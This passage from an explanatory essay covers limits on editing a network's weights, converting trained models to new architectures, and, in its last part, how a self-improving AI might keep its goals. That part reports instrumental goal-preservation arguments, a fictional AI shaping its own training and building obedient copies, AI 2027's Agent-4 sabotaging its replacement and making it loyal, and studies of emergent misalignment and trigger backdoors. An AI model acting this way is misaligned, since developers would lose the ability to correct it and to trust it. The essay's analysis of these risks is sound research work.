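where *C* is the size of the edit in bits. With *C* = 7,726 and *m* = 456,285, this is about 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points. For an edit 15,000 times as large, which is about the size of the original adapters, it would be more than 900 points, so the formula would guarantee nothing. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the unedited model's by 9 to 51 points.

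This shows only that the gains are not memorised. Zhu and colleagues see it as evidence of new capabilities, but they did not test whether the unedited model could solve the same problems in many attempts. Some of the gains may also come from answer format. Outside mathematics, the mathematics edit had its largest effect on general knowledge, where the guaranteed accuracy was 25.9 points above the unedited model's score. The graders for both subjects look for a final answer in a box, so the edit may have taught the model to put its answer there.

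### Features that share neurons

Even an editor that has the right information and enough storage must find a change that works. This is harder because networks seem to represent far more features of the input, such as "this text is in French", than they have neurons. They seem to do this by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Finding a change would be easier if each neuron stood for one feature.

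In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles, but three features fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Any two then have an overlap of −0.5, so an edit that responds to one feature with strength 1 responds to each of the others with strength −0.5. A neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs can remove this interference when only one feature is present, but several features together can still cause errors.

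Feature directions overlap less when there are more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. One overlap of that size has little effect, but if a text activates 100 other features equally strongly and their overlaps vary randomly in sign, the combined interference is about 10/64, or 16% of the intended signal.

Once a network has this overlap, every editor has to deal with it, but the amount of damage depends on the tools. An editor with a good map of the features could avoid those that matter most, but current maps are incomplete. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that the usual methods assume each component performs only one operation, and that different analyses can produce different explanations of the same behaviour.

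### Interactions and the cost of testing

Good edits can also fail when combined. Suppose a model's internal estimate of a quantity is always 1 too low. Adding 1 in layer 10 corrects it, and so does adding 1 in layer 20, but making both edits leaves it 1 too high. Edits that don't help individually can also work together. Rivadeneira Quintero's addition module needs several parts in successive layers, and one part alone adds no correct answers. A search that keeps only changes that help by themselves would discard every part. With 1,000 candidate edits, there are 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

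Each test also needs enough questions to separate a real gain from luck. Suppose an edit corrects 2% of a model's answers and spoils 1%, for a net gain of one point. Even if both versions answer the same questions, the test needs about 1,200 of them for the gain to be twice the typical random error. Testing 1,000 candidate edits would then take 1.2 million answers. If none had a real effect, about 23 would still pass by chance, so the editor would have to retest those that passed.

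Rare side effects take many tests to detect. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at a 95% confidence level. A better technique for writing weights would not change these numbers for an editor that relies on random testing. Gradients can reduce the number of candidate edits to test, and an editor that could prove what a change does would need fewer tests.

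### Why finding the right circuit can be hard for any editor

An editor might avoid much of this testing by locating the exact part of a network responsible for a behaviour, which interpretability researchers call a circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this is for MLPs. One version of the problem is to find a set of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for a certain input. Trying every set quickly becomes impractical, since a network with 1,000 neurons contains about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20.

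Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can find an answer quickly in every case. The same holds for a problem closer to editing, finding a small set of neurons whose activations, copied from one input, make the network respond to other inputs in the same way. Limiting the search to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty, and in general neither does accepting a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one.

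Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, because it requires ruling out every input on which the circuit might fail. According to Adolfi and colleagues, this partly explains why some circuits look right on a test set but fail on other inputs.

Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case, which an editor may never encounter. The hard cases include networks that someone could construct to encode difficult puzzles, while an editor works on networks that came from training. Training gives some reason for optimism because it is also hard in the worst case. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a three-neuron network can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. Gradient descent still trains networks with billions of weights, because it only has to find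 good weights for the data at hand.

An easier goal can also make the problem manageable. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, though it may contain unnecessary ones. To find one, editors can remove neurons in a fixed order. The whole network produces the behaviour and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron breaks it. Repeatedly halving the range of possible points finds such a neuron in about 20 tests for a million neurons. For some of the harder problems, editors could use SAT solvers, programs that often solve large practical instances of NP-complete problems.

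Many useful edits don't require finding a circuit. ROME can change a fact without showing where the model originally stored it, and Rivadeneira Quintero's agent added new circuits instead of locating old ones. Still, Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests that trained networks don't have a structure that makes circuit-finding problems easy. The hardness results make a fast editor with exact guarantees for every network very unlikely, but they still allow for many edits that work well enough in particular networks.

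### How the limits compare

| Limit | Evidence | Any editor, or only present methods? | What would relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in one pass | Proof that transformers stay within TC⁰; the example of long permutation lists also assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Any editor, and training too, once inputs are long enough | Written intermediate steps or a different architecture |
| Exact storage in one matrix | Linear algebra | Any editor | Approximate values, or more neurons and matrices |
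| Total storage | 16 bits per 16-bit weight by definition; about 2 to 3.6 bits in the main experiments | The 16-bit ceiling holds for any editor; the measured figures describe present training methods | More weights, denser storage or facts kept outside the model |
| Information | Information theory and the experiment with secret numbers | Any editor, for facts that don't follow from what it knows | New data or experiments; for skills with known rules, more computation |
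| Overlapping features and interacting edits | Geometry and failures of combined edits | The overlap affects any editor of such a network; much of the damage comes from present methods | Better maps of features, or networks that keep features apart |
| Cost of testing | Statistics of random samples | Any editor that relies on random tests | Gradients, cheaper tests or proofs of what an edit does |
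| Finding exact circuits | Proofs of NP-hardness for MLPs; the conclusion assumes P ≠ NP | Any editor that must be fast and exact for every network; not necessarily one that needs a useful edit to a particular network | Approximate circuits, SAT solvers, added components or networks with simpler structure |

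## Does a new architecture force retraining from scratch?

A different architecture could relax some of these limits, such as the fixed number of steps in one pass. Although training fits each weight to its place in a particular design, engineers carry most of the weights over to the new one. They can enlarge a network without changing what it computes, or convert a transformer into another kind of language model. Published conversions have used from less than 0.01% to about 50% of the number of tokens used in the original pretraining.

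### Enlarging a network without changing its output

Function-preserving expansion makes a network larger while keeping its outputs the same at first. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) widens a layer by copying some of its neurons with their incoming weights and dividing each outgoing weight among the copies.

Suppose a network with two hidden neurons receives the inputs 3 and 1, and let *f(a)* be *a* when *a* is positive and 0 otherwise. The first neuron computes *f(x₁ − x₂)* = 2 and the second computes *f(x₁ + 2x₂)* = 5. With outgoing weights of 4 and 6, the output is

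*4 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 38*

Copying the second neuron and halving its outgoing weight gives

*4 × 2 + 3 × 5 + 3 × 5 = 38*

The two copies always have the same activation, so the output stays the same for every input. The copies would also receive the same gradients and never learn to do different things. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens therefore add a little noise to them, unless the training method already treats them differently at random.

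To add depth, they insert a layer whose matrix is the identity. This works with the function *f* above because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) notes that two other common functions, sigmoid and tanh, lack this property. A sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, and a second one turns 0.5 into about 0.62. In a transformer, a new layer can start with zeros in its last matrix, so it adds nothing to the residual stream.

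Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens tested widening on an image-recognition network. They trained a small version, with about 30% of the usual weights in most layers, then widened it to full size and trained it further. The widened network reached its final accuracy after roughly 3 million batches of images, while a full-size network started from random weights needed about 5 million to reach the same accuracy. The saving is this large only if the small network already exists, since training it also takes computing.

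They also tried a method that could be applied between any two architectures, in which the new network learned to predict the old one's internal activations. It gave no significant advantage, so the only methods of theirs that worked required a new network that closely resembled the old one.

### Copying layers, experts and attention heads

Developers of language models have used rougher versions of the same idea. To build SOLAR 10.7B in 2023, the Korean company Upstage took two copies of a 32-layer model with Mistral 7B's weights. It removed the last eight layers from one copy and the first eight from the other, then stacked the rest into a 48-layer model. Repeating a layer sometimes raises scores without training, but repeating this many lowered them at first, and Upstage had to continue pretraining to bring them back up.

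Another way to add weights is to turn an ordinary ("dense") model into a mixture of experts. Each layer then has several MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model have many more weights without using all of them on every token. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes the usual conversion, sparse upcycling, as turning the dense MLPs into experts and continuing pretraining.

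If every expert starts as a copy of the old MLP and the router gives two of them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the layer computes

*0.7 MLP(x) + 0.3 MLP(x) = MLP(x)*

Copying a layer into eight identical experts leaves the output unchanged as long as the router's weights add up to 1, but it adds no capability. The extra parameters become useful only after training has sent different tokens to different experts and made their weights different.

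In grouped-query attention, several attention heads use the same keys and values, which saves memory on long texts. Ainslie and colleagues (2023) converted existing models to this design by averaging the key and value matrices within each group of heads. They then trained the models with about 5% of the original pretraining compute, because averaging changes the output. For example, if one head's key for a token is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1), both heads now use (0.5, 0.5).

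Replacing shared matrices with separate ones is easier. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) give each head its own copy of the shared matrices in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, which leaves the head's keys and values unchanged. In general, adding or copying parts of a network can leave its output unchanged, but merging or removing parts usually changes it.

### Replacing attention with a memory of fixed size

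A more drastic change is to replace attention itself. An attention head keeps the key and value of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 5 billion comparisons per head. Linear attention instead adds the product of each token's value *v* and key *k* to one matrix *S*, as Schmidhuber's fast weights do. A common version also makes older content fade:

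*S ← λS + vkᵀ*

*output = Sq*

Here *λ* is a number slightly below 1, and the query *q* determines what the token retrieves. The computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. State-space models such as Mamba use closely related rules.

The new layer can reuse the matrices that computed keys, values and queries in the old one, but the old layer has nothing that corresponds to *λ*. If *λ* is 0.99, a token's contribution shrinks to 0.7% of its original size after 500 more tokens, so a bad choice of *λ* could erase almost all information from the previous page. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) reports that only copying the old matrices often gives the converted model such a poor start that much of its training goes to repairing the damage.

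Converters therefore use distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs or internal activations. MOHAWK (2024) first matches how each layer mixes information between tokens, then each layer's output, and finally the predictions of the whole model. LoLCATs (2024) trains linear attention to imitate the original attention and then repairs the remaining errors with LoRA. RADLADS (2025) produces models without any ordinary attention. Chen, Thai and colleagues built on RADLADS to make hybrids, which keep ordinary attention in some layers. Their method, HALO, has five steps:

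1. Copy each attention layer's matrices into a new linear-attention layer.
2. Train each new layer separately to give the same output as the attention layer it may replace. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) points out that all the layers can train in parallel, because none depends on the others.
3. Replace one attention layer at a time and measure the damage. Keep the quarter of the attention layers that matter most for recalling details from a text, relative to their effect on common-sense reasoning.
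4. Train the whole hybrid on 1 billion tokens to match the original model's predictions.
5. Fine-tune it on another 1 billion tokens, using longer texts.

Step 4 minimises the KL divergence between the old model's probabilities *p* and the new model's probabilities *p′* for the next token:

*D = Σ p ln(p / p′)*

If the old model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the new one gives each 0.5, *D* is about 0.19. *D* is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities. Ordinary text provides only the token that came next, while the old model provides a probability for every possible token. This extra information is probably one reason conversion needs so little text. Another is that the MLPs, which hold much of the model's knowledge, start with their old weights.

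Chen, Thai and colleagues used 2.3 billion tokens in total to convert Qwen3 models, less than 0.01% of the data used to pretrain those models. The earlier conversions to hybrids that they list used between 7 billion and 400 billion tokens, with Jet-Nemotron (2025) using the most. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes a newer pipeline, FlashMorph, which also aligns the layers, chooses which to keep, distils and then fine-tunes on long texts.

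### What converted models lose

The main loss is recall over long texts. Chen, Thai and colleagues hid a piece of information in texts of different lengths and tested whether versions of Qwen3-1.7B could find it. The converted versions in the table all went through their pipeline, each with a different choice of attention layers.

| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Common-sense reasoning | Recall, 8K tokens | 32K | 128K | 256K |
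|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 38.6 | 18.4 |
| Converted, a quarter of attention layers kept, chosen by HALO | 55.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 79.9 | 74.3 |
| Converted, a quarter kept, evenly spaced in the second half | 55.8 | 42.5 | 50.5 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Converted, no attention layers kept, as in RADLADS | 56.0 | 64.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The three converted versions are almost equal in common-sense reasoning, so short tests alone would not reveal that one of them has almost no recall at 32,000 tokens. Its recall is poor because *S* has a fixed size. With keys of 128 numbers, *S* can return at most 128 independent values exactly, and a long text contains far more. The remaining attention layers can still access every earlier token.

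The HALO model does better than the original at 128,000 tokens and beyond. Most of this improvement comes from a new way of encoding each token's position in the text. When Chen, Thai and colleagues kept the usual position signals in the attention layers, recall at 128,000 tokens was only 19.7.

Conversion may also weaken behaviour that developers added after pretraining, such as following instructions. HALO trains on educational web text, which contains few examples of that behaviour. Chen, Thai and colleagues say all existing methods for making such hybrids share this shortcoming, and they consider it an open question how to restore the behaviour efficiently.

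Converted models also struggle with long answers. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* notes that the text a reasoning model has already written matters more and more as it continues. Ordinary distillation trains the converted model on existing text, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. If the model had a 0.1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each token, 86% of its 2,000-token answers would contain one. On-policy distillation instead trains the model on text it writes itself, which gives it that practice.

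*ET* (2026) reports that image and video generators converted in similar ways also usually need distillation or fine-tuning to recover their original performance.

### From left-to-right writing to diffusion

Conversion can also change the order in which a model writes. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right and each token can draw only on earlier ones. A diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills in several at a time, using the text on both sides. Both kinds can use the same weight matrices. To convert an autoregressive model, researchers let the model attend to later tokens and train it to restore masked tokens.

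A sudden switch can ruin the model. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, explain that it often makes training unstable and severely damages the knowledge from pretraining. They treat an autoregressive model as a diffusion model that works on blocks of one token, then change the block size gradually:

1. They raise it from 1 to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, at which point the whole training text is one block.
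2. They train the model at that size on a large amount of text.
3. They lower it again, for example to 32, because a model with small blocks runs faster.

Other conversion methods protect the old knowledge differently. According to Bie and colleagues, RND1 switches at once but restricts changes to some of the layers. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) keeps the model's internal representations close to the original's throughout training.

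Diffusion models trained from scratch had mostly stayed at or below 8 billion weights. Bie and colleagues say these models still lagged behind the best autoregressive models, largely because of smaller training sets and less mature software. They started from existing models instead and produced diffusion models with 16 billion and 100 billion weights. *BYOD* (2026) estimates that training the original 8-billion-weight LLaDA from scratch would cost about $675,000 at its standard prices. It instead converts models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Ministral families using one inexpensive method based on LoRA.

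### Conversions with up to a trillion weights

Bie and colleagues converted models from Ant Group's Ling 2.0 family, which also supplied the starting weights for two hybrids with linear attention. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that the smaller hybrid trained on 600 billion tokens and the larger on 1 trillion, or 3% and 5% of the 20 trillion tokens used to train the originals. After a further stage of training, the hybrids recovered more than 98% of the original performance in most categories. These covered programming, mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and language understanding, so this figure is weak evidence about recall over long texts.

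In 2026, Ant Group converted a Ling model with about a trillion weights. *Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an upgrade "instead of training from scratch". According to the model card for *Ling-2.6-1T-base*, the developers first converted some attention layers to linear attention and let the model adjust. They then converted the remaining ones to a form of attention with compressed keys and values, let the model adjust again, and trained the full model. In the finished model, 70 of the 80 layers use linear attention and 10 use the compressed form.

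| Test | Before conversion | After conversion and further training |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20.9 | 38.3 |
| LongBench v2 (long texts) | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| GSM8K | 89.3 | 93.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult general questions) | 67.9 | 67.8 |

These are the developers' own scores. Training took about 9.6 trillion tokens in total, nearly half of the 20 trillion that *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports for Ling 2.0. Much of that text was new, including factual data, mathematics and long documents, which probably explains the rise on SimpleQA better than the change of attention does. To separate the two effects, the developers would have to train an unconverted copy on the same text. The scores do show that a model of this size can undergo a major design change without an obvious drop in performance on standard tests.

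### OpenAI Five and Rerun

To test whether inherited weights hold a design back, researchers can train a second model from scratch on the same final design. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens did this for image recognition. OpenAI did it on a much larger scale in 2019 with OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained one agent for ten months while its network, its inputs and the rules of the game kept changing (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The team carried the agent through more than twenty changes by what they called surgery.

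They gave new neurons random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. In the small network above, a third neuron of this kind would leave the output at 38, and training could then raise its outgoing weight if the neuron proved useful. New inputs also started with zero weights.

The biggest operation increased the network's memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units and its weights from 44 million to 157 million. It could not preserve the network's behavior exactly, because these units feed their activity back to one another. Large random weights would have disturbed the old units, and zeros would have left the new ones permanently identical to one another. Berner and colleagues therefore used the largest random values that did not noticeably harm the agent's play.

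They had no good way to remove parts, so the agent kept receiving obsolete inputs, fixed at constant values. One leftover was a set of 128 trained numbers from an abandoned experiment. While debugging, a team member found that setting them to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against the unchanged version, an improvement that ten months of training had not produced. Changing the numbers in other random directions always made the agent worse, and Berner and colleagues could not explain why zero was special.

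After the championship, they trained a new agent, called Rerun, from random weights with the final network and rules.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Start | June 2018, then over twenty surgeries | Random weights, final design |
| Duration | 10 months | 2 months |
| Training compute, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

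A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day. OpenAI gave a slightly different figure for OpenAI Five, 800, in its own announcement.

Rerun became much stronger than OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the compute, but inherited weights may not explain the difference. Rerun also avoided months of practice under outdated rules and many live experiments with the training settings, some of which went badly. It could start with the final design only because the work on OpenAI Five had produced that design. A cleaner test would move an older agent to the final design and train it with Rerun's settings and compute.

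The compute figures aren't fully comparable either. They count only the updates to the weights, which made up roughly 30% of the cost, and OpenAI Five's total excludes compute used before the team's last restart. But Berner and colleagues stopped Rerun while it was still improving, so its lead might have grown.

Surgery saved time while the design was still changing. Training from scratch after each of twenty major changes would have taken about 40 months instead of 10, although the team would probably have made fewer changes. A new version of the game also appeared shortly before the championship. The team switched to it eight days before the match, too late for a new two-month run.

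Making changes gradually may even have made it easier to learn to use one item, which falls to the ground when its owner dies, where opponents can pick it up. Rerun's play got worse when it began to use this item. OpenAI Five had no such trouble, and it had already trained for months when the item was introduced.

### When inherited weights help, and why they still need training

Reusing a trained network's weights in a new architecture works best when the new design can compute what the old one did. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens found no loss of final accuracy after widening a network, and Ling's developers reported gains after a much larger change. Reusing weights also helps when a design is so new that no one has paid for a full training run, as with large diffusion models.

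Converting a trained model to a new architecture can limit the new design's performance when the way the old model works doesn't suit the new parts. Chen, Thai and colleagues say that distilled hybrids typically do worse than those trained from scratch. Their new position scheme also generalized better to longer texts in small models trained from scratch, which scored 93.5% on recall at 64 times their training length. Those models had only 500 million weights, so the comparison with the converted ones is loose. One possible reason for these gaps is that distillation rewards the new model for imitating the old one, even where the new design could do better. Later training on ordinary text can correct this, but it takes more compute.

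A developer who can afford to retrain may do best to reuse the existing weights while the design is changing, then train from scratch once it has settled. Training Rerun from scratch added only about 20% to OpenAI Five's compute, but restarting a trillion-weight language model would mean repeating all of pretraining.

Neither kind of inheritance removes the need for training. An exact expansion gives the same answers as before, and its new neurons or experts only add capacity for later training to use. In a conversion between families, the new model may be unable to reproduce the old one with any weights, since a matrix of fixed size can't store a long text exactly. Researchers then usually use gradient descent to find the best approximation.

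Direct calculation can replace part of the retraining. *Taylor-Calibrate* measures how the original attention layers behave, uses the results to set the new layers' decay and gates, and then briefly aligns each layer. Models converted this way needed 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer training tokens to reach the same level of recovery as models that started from simply copied weights.

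## What do these limits mean for an AI that wants to improve and keep its goals?

Engineers who carry old weights into a new design judge the result mainly by its test scores. An AI that was improving itself would also care whether the new version pursued the same goals. This gives it a reason to prefer editing its own weights to training a successor, which one can set out in four steps:

1. An AI with goals has reason to become more capable.
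2. It also has reason to keep its present goals.
3. Editing its own weights seems to put those goals at less risk than training a new system.
4. If edits give only small gains, the AI must retrain to improve much, and then it has to make sure the new system shares its goals.

The argument applies to an AI that plans ahead and has fairly stable goals. The AI only has to act as if it were pursuing something, and it doesn't need to have feelings or desires.

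### Why an AI would want to improve without changing its goals

Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) made an early case that AIs would want both to improve themselves and to keep their goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, he says that a better algorithm or a faster way of learning would help an AI for the rest of its existence. But a change that subtly altered its goals could make it behave badly by its present standards for just as long. For example, a book-loving AI that was given the goal of burning books would start to work against everything it had wanted. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything.

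In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the motive to keep one's goals "goal-content integrity". It covers only final goals, because an intelligent agent will often change its intermediate goals as it learns. Bostrom adds that an agent might still change a final goal to make its promises credible to others, or because it wants to be the kind of agent that has certain values. The motive to become more capable has exceptions too, since an agent with reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence of its own.

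The two motives can conflict, and a simple calculation shows how an AI might weigh them. Suppose it now expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal. A change would raise this to *g* units if the goal survives, but with probability *p* the goal changes and the new version does *L* units of harm by the old standard. The change is worth making if

*(1 − p)g − pL > 1*

If a version with the wrong goals would do as much harm as a version with the right goals would do good, then *L* = *g*. A 10% improvement is then worth at most a 4.5% risk of ending up with the wrong goals, and a tenfold improvement is worth up to 45%, so an edit with a small gain has to be very safe.

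Risks also add up over a series of edits. If each edit gives a 10% improvement and has a 2% chance of changing the AI's goal, 25 edits would make the AI about 11 times as effective, but with a 40% chance of changing its goal. That is nearly as risky as the riskiest single retraining the AI should accept for a tenfold gain. This calculation assumes that the gains keep multiplying, but most of the self-updating language models tested so far stopped improving after a round or two.

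### Why a successor might not share the goals

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI would find a more capable successor about as hard to align as people would. An AI seems to have one advantage over people, who have no formula for what they want. It may be able to read and copy its objective function, the formula that determined its rewards in training.

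Salib's main reply is that training can give a system goals that differ from the objective it was trained on. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, so it seemed to value the keys themselves.

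The same thing could happen between an AI and its successor. Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded for making paper clips but came to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective, but the successor finds that casting paper clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI regards it as a failure. To pass on its actual goal, the first AI would have to find that goal in its own weights, where it isn't stored in a readable form.

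Copying the objective can also fail if the objective rewards each AI only for the paper clips it makes itself, because the two systems will then compete for metal.

Salib considers two ways to gain capability without new training. An AI could make millions of copies of itself. The copies would have identical goals, but if the goal were something like "maximise the metal that I bend", they would compete with each other. Large groups also often behave in ways that none of their members intended. The AI could instead run on faster hardware. Salib thinks this is less risky for the AI's goals, but it might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

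He concludes that an AI able to improve itself would probably notice the danger before it could solve it, and would therefore wait. He predicts that progress will pause for a time at around human level, "at least if AIs have their way". But developers currently decide when to train a new model, so an AI's reluctance would slow progress only if it could refuse the work or sabotage it.

### Would editing avoid the problem?

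Salib's argument is strongest against gradient training. He applies it both to training a new model and to further training the existing one, since either could change what the system values. A direct edit could in principle avoid this, because an editor that understood the network could choose a change that didn't affect its goals.

In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that current AIs understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. They expect this to change, perhaps because an AI learns to edit its weights or because it designs a more comprehensible kind of AI.

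The book's fictional AI, Sable, has not reached that point. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable realises that gradient descent would alter its goals and that it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand. It therefore leaves its design alone and looks for other ways to gain influence. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes two of these ways from the book. Sable repeats certain thoughts while working on mathematics problems, so that its developer's next round of training will strengthen them. It also builds versions of itself that are more intelligent in one narrow field but less independent, so that they follow orders.

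In AI in Context's video version of the story, Sable does fine-tune itself. The makers changed this to keep the story simple and closer to current AI. Both versions are fiction, so they can show which options an AI might have but not which it would choose.

Writing on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, Salib notes that an AI that modifies itself also risks ending up with different goals, and that the modified AI would not want to change back. With direct edits, an AI could reduce this risk by letting an unedited copy of itself decide whether to accept each one. The copy would still need a test that could detect a change of goals.

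### How *AI 2027* treats the choice

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of rapid AI progress, includes further training, a new architecture and direct editing of weights. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, runs short of computing power and replaces giant new training runs with almost continuous reinforcement learning on its existing models. A model called Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3, with the same weights and goals, but its goals gradually change during this training.

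In the scenario, a model may learn to behave exactly as its trainers want while privately disregarding what they intend. Further training might then change its goals very little, because its behaviour already looks right. If so, retraining would pose less risk to an AI's goals than Salib suggests, at least when it starts from the AI's own weights.

Agent-4's next task is to design Agent-5, which will have a very different architecture. Agent-4 works slowly on research that would lead to its own replacement and secretly tries to make Agent-5 loyal to it. At first it understands little about how an AI's goals work, but it has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed.

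Agent-4 also has no single, settled goal to preserve, because training has left it with many conflicting drives. It has to decide what its goals are, but it postpones most of that decision and gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Yudkowsky and Soares see a similar difficulty, since an AI that examined its own drives might decide to drop some of them, for example by replacing curiosity with a calculation of how useful new information would be.

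In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 learns to understand its own circuits, untangles them, and rewrites many of its weights as readable code. The result is Agent-5. This is the most ambitious form of weight editing, since it both raises capability and lets Agent-4 choose its successor's goals. *AI 2027* compares guessing about such an AI to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. So far, however, language models have interpreted and edited only networks much smaller than themselves.

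### A small change in weights can be a large change in values

Editing can leave nearly all of a network's weights unchanged, but research on emergent misalignment shows that this is a poor guarantee of safety. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and sometimes claimed that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

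Training on the same code did not have this effect when Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code itself was not the cause. The model apparently learned something more general from the first dataset, such as a willingness to harm the user.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues then produced the effect with a much smaller change. They trained a single rank-one adapter on bad medical advice and added it to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which made the model's answers misaligned on other subjects too. A rank-one adapter can push a layer's output in only one direction, but that direction may affect how the model responds to many kinds of question.

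These experiments show that an AI can't judge the risk to its goals by counting how many weights an edit changes. They don't show that an edit meant to improve arithmetic would also change a model's values, because they used harmful examples. They also measured answers rather than goals, and a model can give bad answers without pursuing any goal.

The gated modules that an AI agent wrote into two language models are counterevidence. They stay inactive unless the prompt contains their trigger, so on all other prompts they don't affect whatever produces the model's values.

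But this protection depends on the edit being narrow. An edit that improved general reasoning would have to be active on a large share of inputs, including those where the AI decides what to do. The edits that are easiest to prove safe therefore add the least to general capability. An editor could escape this trade-off if it could find the parts of the network that carry the goals and avoid them, but nobody has shown how to do this in a large language model.

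Testing the edited copy would help, but it could miss a change that appears only in rare situations. Betley and colleagues trained a model that gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a trigger. An AI that tested such a copy without knowing the trigger would probably accept it.

Carrying old weights into a new architecture doesn't guarantee that an AI will keep its goals either, because the conversion may weaken behaviour added after pretraining, when developers try to instil many of the values they want.

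### How much time retraining would cost

An AI that accepted the risk to its goals would still have to wait for each training run to finish. Tom Davidson estimates this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and asks whether retraining every new generation would stop such an explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems do all AI research and each software improvement speeds up the next, even without more hardware.

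He first considers how many times software must double in quality before the pace of progress doubles. Without retraining, his median estimate is five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining, each cycle of progress includes research and then a training run, so both must take half as long for the pace to double. Five doublings halve the research time. A sixth makes training twice as efficient, which lets developers train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time.

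For example, suppose research takes 12 months and training takes 3, for a total of 15. After five doublings of software, research takes 6 months and the whole cycle takes 9. A sixth doubling cuts training to 1.5 months and the cycle to 7.5, half the original. Needing six doublings instead of five makes the acceleration take about 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise have doubled with every doubling of software, retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two, so the acceleration takes twice as long. The calculation also assumes that developers can shorten a training run by spreading it over more processors. If they can't, retraining could slow progress far more.

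Davidson's spreadsheet model gives a larger delay. The model starts just after a 100-day training run has produced an AI that can do all AI research, when software is improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model, though real progress would reach some other limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
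|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With a 100-day first run, retraining makes the process take 3 to 3.5 times as long. Davidson attributes the gap between this and the 20% figure to the length of training runs at the start. His simple calculation assumes that runs get shorter as progress speeds up, so they are short by the time AI does all the research. The spreadsheet assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, while runs still take 100 days. With a 30-day first run, the process takes 2 to 2.5 times as long. Retraining should cause less delay if automation arrives more gradually.

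How the spreadsheet divides computing power probably explains part of the remaining delay. All of it goes to research when there is no retraining, but half goes to training when there is, so research would be slower even if each training run finished instantly.

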